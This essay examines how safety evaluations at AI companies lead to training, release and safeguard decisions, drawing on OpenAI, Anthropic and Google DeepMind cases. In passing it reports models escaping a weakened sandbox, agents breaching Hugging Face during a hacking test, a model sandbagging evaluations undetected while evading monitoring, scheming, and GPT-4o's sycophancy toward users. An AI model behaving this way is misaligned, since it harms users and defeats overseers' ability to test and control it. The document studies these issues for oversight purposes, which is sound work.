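# What makes AI safety evaluations change decisions inside AI companies

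## What safety evaluations are and which decisions they feed

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do or tends to do, used to judge the risk the model poses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models test their new models this way. Researchers typically give the model a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. The companies use the results when they decide whether to keep training a model, let their own staff use it or release it to the public. Whether a bad result changes those decisions depends as much on the organisation around the test as on the test itself.

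*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluations into two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model has skills that could cause great harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use its skills harmfully, whatever its builders intended.

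Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from a capability test and an alignment test that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026. In the capability test, the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published security flaws. In the alignment test, Anthropic put the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a program. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the 1,800-odd tasks were impossible to solve without leaving it. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier version.

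A high capability score is hard to dispute because the model did the task, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, extra training or more computation, and it can change the result a great deal. Shevlane and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance. Alignment tests have a different weakness, which is that good behaviour in the tested settings may not carry over to others, particularly if the model can tell a test from real use. Both versions of Claude 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

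### Five decisions

A test result can bear on five decisions:

- **Training:** whether to start, continue, pause or change a training run.
- **Internal use:** whether the company's own staff and systems may use the model before, or without, a public release.
- **Public release:** whether to release the model, when, and to whom.
- **Safeguards:** which protections to put around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests or monitors that stop unauthorised actions.
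- **Security:** how closely to guard the model's files, above all its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra involved all five within four weeks. Under the company's rules, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. This is a threshold, a level of ability or risk, set in advance, at which a company says it will act. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened protection of the weights and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.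 By August 18, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, was on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, reports that further tests confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had by then restarted the large training run and decided to open the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. Alignment results supported release. In tasks that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that a model of this class must now pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

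The case is good evidence that tests can change decisions, with two reservations. First, the evaluation results can't explain the whole slowdown. In the preceding weeks, AI agents running one of OpenAI's own hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after that incident. The results explain the August 7 measures much better. Second, an unwelcome result did not delay the release. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The company published the finding and called the trend serious, but released the model on the grounds that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

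Release decisions are rarely a simple yes or no. Anthropic at first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Mythos class of models and gave only a handful of organisations access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company put a version with safeguards on general sale less than three months later. The current public version, described on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, passes many questions on cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, though security teams and life scientists can apply for looser limits. So when a model gets a worrying capability score, the company will often use it to decide who gets which version, and may change the release date only a little.

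### The 2023 blueprint and the policies that followed

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed that test results should feed a risk assessment, which should then inform decisions on training, deployment, security and disclosure. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and non-profit groups. At the time, few tests covered catastrophic dangers. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) described the scheme in four phases.

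Before training, the developer tests weaker models and tries to forecast the planned model's abilities. During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals. If a result is worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause the run while researchers study the cause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. Before deployment, the company's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the model, and a second risk assessment covers whether to deploy it and with what protections. After deployment, the developer keeps monitoring and testing, and can restrict or withdraw the model at any time. Under this scheme, internal use might also need its own tests, for instance where a company's engineers rely on a model to write code. Throughout, developers report results to regulators, other developers and researchers.

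The risk assessment in the middle is needed because a score alone doesn't establish the risk. The danger from a model that finds 90% of known flaws depends on who can use it and what they could attack. General risk management makes the same separation, but its terms are easily confused with those used in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard process to AI. In that process, gathering evidence about a risk is part of "risk analysis", while "risk evaluation" is the later step in which an organisation compares the risk with criteria it has already set and decides whether to accept it. An AI safety evaluation is part of risk analysis, so someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

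The blueprint left open whether the assessments would "inform (or bind)" the company's decisions. If they only inform decisions, executives can still weigh a result against a launch date, whereas binding assessments require executives to fix their response before they know the result.

AI companies' frontier safety policies set out how they test their most capable models and what they do with the results. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* that December. In the 2025 version, the company promises not to deploy models that reach the framework's thresholds until it has built sufficient safeguards.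 Google DeepMind published *The Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

The policies do not all cover the points that connect a test to an action. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve cover accountability, but nine cover how often to test, eight cover conditions for halting development and seven cover elicitation. The policies also keep changing. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it three times by the end of May.

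Companies publish evaluation results in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's tests and safeguards. NPR found that these cards can give little detail on how a company reached its results. A risk report is published periodically, not for a particular release, and argues how much risk a company's models pose overall. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

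Outside evaluators are people or organizations not employed by the developer who test its models or review its safety claims. Some, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. According to NPR, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture.

### Six links between a test and an action

For a dangerous result to change what a company does, six things have to go right.

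1. **Someone runs the test in time.** A result that arrives after the release can still lead to a withdrawal or a fix, but it cannot inform the release. The same holds for internal use, which often starts earlier.
2. **The test measures what it should.** Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Scores can also come out too high. Astra got 100% on one hacking test, and OpenAI, concerned that the model might have met the material in training, built a new test from 20 more recent flaws.
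3. **The result reaches a decision-maker.** In the Astra case this took days. Shevlane and colleagues recommended a testing group separate from the teams that build the model, reporting directly to the organisation's leaders. The reason for the separation is that builders also run tests of their own, over and over, to improve a model (development evaluations), and these serve a different purpose from arm's-length tests that inform a release decision (assurance evaluations).
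4. **That person has the authority to act.** The clearest form of authority is a sign-off, a formal approval without which a model may not go to the next stage.
5. **That person has reason to act.** Delay costs money and can break promises. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to give customers or investors firm release dates, and to keep other useful work ready for the computers that a paused training run would leave idle. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the incentive, competence and influence to change a decision, which joins this link to the authority in the one before.
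6. **The company carries the action out.** A decision to add safeguards still needs engineers and computing power. OpenAI put the cost of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation it monitors. Eleven days after the first Astra announcement, a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

A chain like this is weaker than any of its parts. Suppose that each link holds 90% of the time and that the links fail independently of one another. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9 multiplied by itself six times:

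0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

A company that is good at every step would therefore fail to act on nearly half of the results that should have changed its decisions. To act on 90% of them, it would need each step to succeed about 98.3% of the time.

The 90% is only an illustration, and real links are not independent. A hurried launch can both cut testing short and make executives less willing to listen. When failures cluster like this, the chain holds more than 53% of the time, up to a limit of 90% if all six links always fail together. If the failures never coincide, the figure drops to 40%. Strengthening one link can also weaken another. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its deadline because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval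 helps the second link but somewhat weakens the first.

The arithmetic also suggests where effort should go. If five links each hold 90% of the time, but the person who receives the results has the authority to act in only half of the cases, the whole chain holds about 30% of the time. Perfect tests would raise that to 33%. Giving that person the authority to act in 90% of cases would raise it to 53%.

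## When a test result can change a decision

A test has decision value only if at least one of its possible results would lead the company to act differently. If executives would release a model whether the result was good or bad, the test may still teach researchers something, but it doesn't affect the release. Decision theorists call this decision value the value of information, defined as the expected value of choosing after seeing the result minus the expected value of choosing without it.

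### A worked example

Suppose a company has finished a model and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is hazardous. The company can release the model now or add safeguards first. Releasing now is worth +10 if the model is safe and −50 if it is hazardous, counting the gains and losses of everyone affected. Adding safeguards first is worth +2 either way, because the safeguards prevent the harm but cost time and money.

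Without a test, releasing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That beats 2, so the company releases.

Suppose the company now has a test that raises an alarm for 80% of hazardous models and 10% of safe ones. The company adds safeguards after an alarm and releases the model if there is none.

| Outcome | Probability | Action | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model, no alarm | 0.81 | Release | +10 | +8.10 |
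| Hazardous model, no alarm | 0.02 | Release | −50 | −1.00 |
| Safe model, false alarm | 0.09 | Safeguards first | +2 | +0.18 |
| Hazardous model, alarm | 0.08 | Safeguards first | +2 | +0.16 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | | **+7.44** |

Deciding based on the test result is worth about 7.4, which is about 3.4 more than deciding without it. The company should run the test as long as it costs less than that difference, including the cost of delay.

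The gain comes from alarms that push the company's estimate of the chance of a hazard above the break-even point. If that chance is p, releasing now is worth 10 − 60p, which is more than 2 only while p is below about 13%. The company starts with an estimate of 10%. An alarm raises it to 47% (0.08 out of 0.17), while no alarm lowers it to about 2%.

A test loses most of this value when the testers are rushed or underfunded. If they catch only 20% of hazardous models, with the same rate of false alarms, an alarm raises the estimated probability of a hazard to 18%. That still justifies safeguards, but the testers miss eight hazardous models in ten. Deciding based on the result is worth 4.3, and the test adds only about 0.3 of that.

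If the result comes after the release, even an accurate test is useless for the release decision unless the company can still withdraw the model, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

The test is also worth nothing if the person deciding bears too little of the harm. Suppose they enjoy the full benefit of a release but bear only a tenth of the harm. Their loss from a hazardous release then falls from 50 to 5, and their break-even point rises from 13% to 53%. An alarm raises the estimate only to 47%, so they release whatever the test result. Even if the test caught every hazard, an alarm would raise the estimate to just under 53%, so better detection alone would not change the decision. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 7% would change it, and so would raising the decider's share of the harm from 10% to 15%.

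The numbers are invented, and no company can estimate the chance of a catastrophe this precisely. But a company can ask, before it runs a test, which result would make it act differently and whether the people in charge would agree.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

In the example, everyone draws the same conclusion from an alarm, but a real executive can accept the result and dispute what it means. An executive who put the chance of a hazard at 1% before the test would put it at only about 7% after an alarm, and would release the model. Executives can easily become this confident when the launch is days away. If they explain away half of all alarms, the test loses half its value.

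A threshold leaves less room for this, because the company chooses its response before anyone knows the result. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same order in standard risk management, where the criteria come before the measurements.

Thresholds can also change what a company does before it has any test results. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy led staff to develop more accurate classifiers by making safeguards a requirement for launching new models. These classifiers are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. The claim about the policy's effect is Anthropic's own, but the company does use the classifiers.

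Thresholds fail in at least three ways, and the history of Anthropic's policy has examples of them all.

A vaguely worded threshold can make it hard to tell whether a test result should change a decision. Anthropic's thresholds describe real-world abilities, such as giving significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon, but its tests measure something narrower. By February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that its staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

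A company can change the thresholds it sets for itself. In October 2024 Anthropic changed what its policy required if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The first version required stricter safeguards, but the revised version required only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first described, did not call for the stricter standard. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This puts the burden of proof on those who say the model is safe, but it also makes the decision depend on judgement rather than a test score.

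The February 2026 revision went much further. GovAI found that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic had also merged two thresholds for models that automate AI research into one, keeping the higher bar. Previously, the company would have had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher.

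The main reason Anthropic gave in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judges that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

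GovAI gives another reason, which concerns the tests directly. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A harsh enough consequence therefore leads people to argue about whether a result counts instead of what to do about it, and ambiguous tests make that easier.

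**Conditions tied to rivals.** Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities of that type and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would already have raised the risk and limited how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

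Anthropic's policy had an exception of this kind from the start. According to GovAI, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version covered any rival that had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version reverses the default. Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and raises it if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. It promises to delay development where necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model. It promises the same if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it must match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

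The worked example helps explain these clauses. If a rival's model would cause most of the harm anyway, a company's own release adds only a small part of the 50, and its break-even point rises just as it does for a decider who bears a tenth of the harm. If that premise is true, one company's restraint achieves little. But every company can say the same about the others, and a clause of this kind makes a safety decision depend on guesses about a competitor's unreleased models as well as on the company's own tests.

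Critics of the 2026 revision object more to the broken promise than to the revision's logic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the commitment. But he argues that people had relied on it, and that removing it makes future promises by AI companies less believable. He also expects the behaviour of rivals to become an excuse for going ahead at almost any level of risk. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka nonetheless calls the old policy "obviously unworkable". GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and partly because the new risk reports would disclose more.

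A commitment is weak if the people it restrains can withdraw it, as the critics say. But Anthropic's defenders are also right that keeping a rule nobody intends to follow does harm, because it gives staff an incentive to find that the model has not crossed the threshold. Together, these points suggest that a voluntary threshold works when the company can afford the response it requires. Anthropic met its requirements for stricter safeguards in 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, but it withdrew the pause commitment before the more expensive requirements came due.

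### Three release decisions

The companies' own accounts of three releases show how much test results drove what they did. The companies have an interest in looking good, but two of the accounts include admissions that reflect badly on the company.

#### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release it.

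OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and habits. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on their impressions, but decided to launch because users seemed to like it.

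OpenAI relied on an A/B test that was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and an A/B test that counts the same kind of approval tends to favour flattery too. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. Only the safety evaluations, which focused on harm by malicious users, could directly block a launch. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

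So a measurement of popularity drove the decision. The testers' unease might have changed the outcome, since executives discussed it, but no rule required them to give it any weight. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this the biggest miss in the affair. After monitoring the released model for two days, OpenAI changed its standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because ChatGPT runs on servers it controls.

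OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

#### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. The protections, which it calls the ASL-3 Standard, include classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the secure systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the weights.

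Anthropic's policy required the stricter standard if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the key tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 needed it. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

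Here the test result did affect the decision, in large part because of how Anthropic had framed the question. If the policy had required proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, the same scores would not have triggered the protections. Preparation also mattered. Anthropic had expected since the release of Sonnet 3.7 that a coming model might need the protections, and had started work on them before any test result made them necessary.

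Having safeguards nearly ready can lower the value of a test. Suppose that in the worked example adding safeguards is worth +8 instead of +2, because most of the work is finished. The company should then add them even without a test, and the test's value drops from 3.4 to about 0.5. The test is now useful only for showing when the company can safely do without the safeguards. Anthropic did something close to this with Opus 4. It applied the protections first, kept testing, and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

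#### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of its Mythos class with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it restricted access because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and it chose partners that could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Fortune reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year (Nolan, 2026).

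The evidence for this was unusually concrete. According to the announcement that Willison (2026) quoted, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before other developers had similar models.

Yet no threshold required the restriction. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI had noted that the version of the policy adopted six weeks earlier no longer mentioned cyber operations, and that earlier versions had listed them only as something under assessment. The company's most drastic response to a capability finding thus came from its leaders' judgement. This supports flexible policies, since leaders who wait for a written trigger will miss dangers that nobody wrote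 down. It also means that nothing would have obliged Anthropic to do the same if the finding had been less dramatic or the launch more urgent.

The findings are the most likely cause of the decision, but outsiders can't rule out other causes. A limited launch with some of the world's largest technology companies is also commercially attractive, and Anthropic's explanation is almost the only evidence about its motives. The restriction didn't apply inside Anthropic, which had made an early version available for internal use on February 24, after an alignment review.

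Even the reporting rules were open to dispute. When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how that model changes its risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of missing this deadline, while Anthropic treated the April 7 announcement as the deployment date.

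### Why reviewers rejected scores alone

In all three cases, the outcome depended on things outside the test: which evidence could block a launch, who carried the burden of proof, and what the company's leaders thought prudent. An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case raised this as a general objection. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

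DeepMind's case concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had such goals. A model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how its developers oversee it. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

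In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months trying to break this argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for making its structure unusually clear, but found that the tests supported a narrower conclusion than the one DeepMind drew. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. The results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably behave this way in the tests, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked the awareness that would matter in real use. DeepMind had also not shown that the tests drew out the model's full ability.

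The reviewers' deeper objection would also apply to better tests. In aviation and similar industries, engineers may have to show that a catastrophic failure has a probability of about one in a billion. Testing a system from the outside cannot establish that. By a standard statistical rule, a tester would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of such a rate, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Engineers therefore also examine how an organisation builds, changes and supervises the product.

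Barrett and colleagues identified four gaps that a case built only on scores leaves open:

- **Changes to the model.** A test covers one version. Developers keep updating their models, and without controls on changes and fresh tests the old result says little about the new version. GPT-4o is a good illustration, since the April 2025 update was one of several to a model that had been public for almost a year.
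- **The testing system.** Someone independent has to verify the software that runs the tests. It may contain mistakes, and a model in internal use might be able to tamper with it.
- **Governance.** The company needs clear routes for raising a concern and people with the authority to veto a release. Otherwise commercial pressure can override a safety judgement even if the test was sound.
- **Culture and competence.** The people who run and interpret the tests must have the right skills and be free to report problems without blame. DeepMind itself had called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take its human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt". The reviewers thought that a proper check on competence should have caught such weaknesses before anyone used the results as safety evidence.

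The value-of-information example supports the point about governance most directly. If a decision-maker would release a model whatever the result, an accurate test leads to the same outcome as a useless one. The scores don't show whether a company has such a decision-maker.

The review has its own limits. The reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who defend their own work. They had little contact with DeepMind and had to supply their own definition of severe harm. They showed that the case did not justify its conclusion, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They did not test whether AI companies with better governance act more often on bad results, and relied instead on the practice of older industries. The one-in-a-billion standard, applied strictly, would probably rule out every advanced model now in use. The reviewers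 accept that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

They also could not tell from DeepMind's framework or the model's published documentation whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it purely as research. Barrett and colleagues recommend that every safety case name the decision it is meant to support and list the evidence that would overturn its conclusion.

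## Teams that test separately from the teams that build

Barrett and colleagues asked for people who can veto a release and for testers who can report problems without being blamed. Both depend on the testers' position in the company. Builders who test their own model can train it to do well on the test, soften a result to meet a launch date, or miss their own mistakes.

Builders can train towards a test without being dishonest. They run the test, change the model, run it again and keep whatever raises the score. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) names two problems that can follow. One is data contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data. The other is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people aim for it.

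Even choosing the best of several versions distorts a score. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a model that are all equally safe, and each gives a harmful answer to 5% of hostile prompts. The team tests every version on 500 random prompts and picks the one with the best result. Through luck alone, the winner will on average have given harmful answers to only about 3.3% of its prompts, a third less than its true rate. On 500 fresh prompts, its rate will return to about 5%.

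A launch date makes it harder for builders to judge their own model fairly, because many test results need interpretation. A borderline score can be a warning or a fluke, and the people who have to meet the date would prefer a fluke. Even without a deadline, builders who overlooked a danger when they designed the training will probably overlook it again when they design the test.

### Degrees of separation

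At the lowest degree, the builders test their own model. This is normal during training, when they need quick answers.

A company can instead give the tests to a separate team under the same manager. That team can keep its questions secret so that the builders can't train the model towards the test. Separating the teams does little to reduce pressure from the launch date, because the manager who promised the date also decides the testers' priorities and promotions.

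With a separate reporting line, the testers answer to someone who does not run the model project, as Shevlane and colleagues recommended in 2023. The project's budget may still cover the testers' time and computers, though, and then its leaders can restrict testing by withholding money, without giving the testers any orders. Giving the testers a separate budget prevents this.

Outside evaluators are the furthest removed from the teams that build, but they aren't always the most independent. A firm hoping for another contract next year may have more to lose from a damning report than an employee whom only the board can dismiss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that outside auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry.

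### Google DeepMind's two kinds of evaluation

Google DeepMind has published more detail than most companies about how it divides testing work. Weidinger and colleagues, who all worked at Google, describe how the company separated development evaluations from assurance evaluations for its first Gemini models. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) also describes who ran the tests and what the builders learned from them.

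| | Development evaluation | Assurance evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve the model | Inform review and the release decision |
| Who runs it | The builders can, as often as they like | A group outside the development team |
| When | Throughout training | Usually at key milestones or the end of a training run |
| Can the builders see the prompts? | Yes | No |
| What the builders learn | How each version scores | High-level findings only |
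| Who uses the result | The builders | The people who review the model before release |

The safety teams develop the tests, but according to Weidinger and colleagues, most new tests go through several rounds of discussion with the model's builders and with subject experts before the method is settled. So the builders may know roughly how a test works even if they never see the prompts. Their technical knowledge probably makes this worthwhile, but it means that the separation is better at keeping the prompts from the builders than the test's design.

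Feedback is limited because if testers hand over every prompt that the model failed, the builders can train on those prompts, and the next round will mostly measure whether they did. But the builders need some feedback to fix the problem. A high-level finding, for example that the model gives unsafe medical advice in long conversations, shows them where to look without revealing the test prompts.

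Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of its senior experts that reviews work on ethical and safety grounds, and a second council for extreme risks. Before the first Gemini release, the Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn what each assurance evaluation measured and how to interpret the results it would later receive. This preparation is a weaker form of setting a threshold in advance.

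It is less clear how much of this survives. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that assurance evaluations had preceded the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had not yet published a model card, its name for a system card, so outsiders could not check the statement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) no longer uses the term "assurance evaluation". It lists development evaluations, automated attacks on the model, ethics and safety reviews before release, and red teaming, in which people outside the model's development team deliberately try to provoke failures. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, the red teamers belong to Google's Trust & Safety organisation and pass only high-level findings back to the builders.

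The separate team and the limited feedback therefore remain, at least for red teaming. It is unclear from either card whether the company still withholds a fixed set of prompts from the builders. Both cards also give numbers mainly for tests that the builders can optimize for. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind reports that violations fell by 5.45 percentage points from the previous model in the multilingual safety test, which is a development evaluation. It gives no numbers for the red team's results, reporting only that the model met the launch thresholds for child safety and that the testers found "no egregious concerns". A reader who wants to know how safe the model is would learn more from the red team's numbers than from the development numbers.

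The people who built a model can also end up marking their own work if they interpret the test results. Gemini 3 Pro did 3.1 points worse than its predecessor on an automated test of answers to images. Google DeepMind reviewed the flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. That may well be right, but the model card does not identify the reviewers, so readers cannot tell whether they had helped build the model.

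Google DeepMind relies partly on outsiders to test for catastrophic risks. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how independent groups tested the model with their own methods. Staff then compared the findings with Google's own and used them in deciding whether the model had reached a threshold. The one short paragraph on internal governance in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to legal, compliance and safety reviews and clear responsibilities at every level, but doesn't mention a separate testing team.

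### Three lines and an internal auditor

Separating testers from builders also raises the problem of who checks the testers. Banks and many other companies address this with the "three lines" model, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies.

The first line makes the product and owns the risk. In an AI company this means the research leads and product managers, and above them an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line gives the first expert help, but also monitors and challenges it. Schuett would put the risk management team here, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. The legal and compliance team would also be in the second line, and would answer to a chief compliance officer or chief legal officer. The third line is internal audit, the only line independent of management. It checks the work of the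 other two and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee.

The board needs its own source of information because most directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate.

Under this scheme, a separate testing team would usually belong to the second line. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives internal auditors the different job of examining how the company chooses its tests and whether anyone has left out an important danger. They could check how well the tests generalise by trying to predict later results from earlier ones. They would sit in when staff discuss a result and challenge interpretations that look too convenient. They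 would also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its own frontier safety policy. An engineer whose manager wants to ignore a warning could go to them in confidence.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In one survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though this measures opinion rather than accidents. Critics point out that banks had second lines before past scandals, and that these were often too close to the profit-makers or too unskilled to challenge them. With several layers of checking, everyone may also assume that somebody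 else is responsible.

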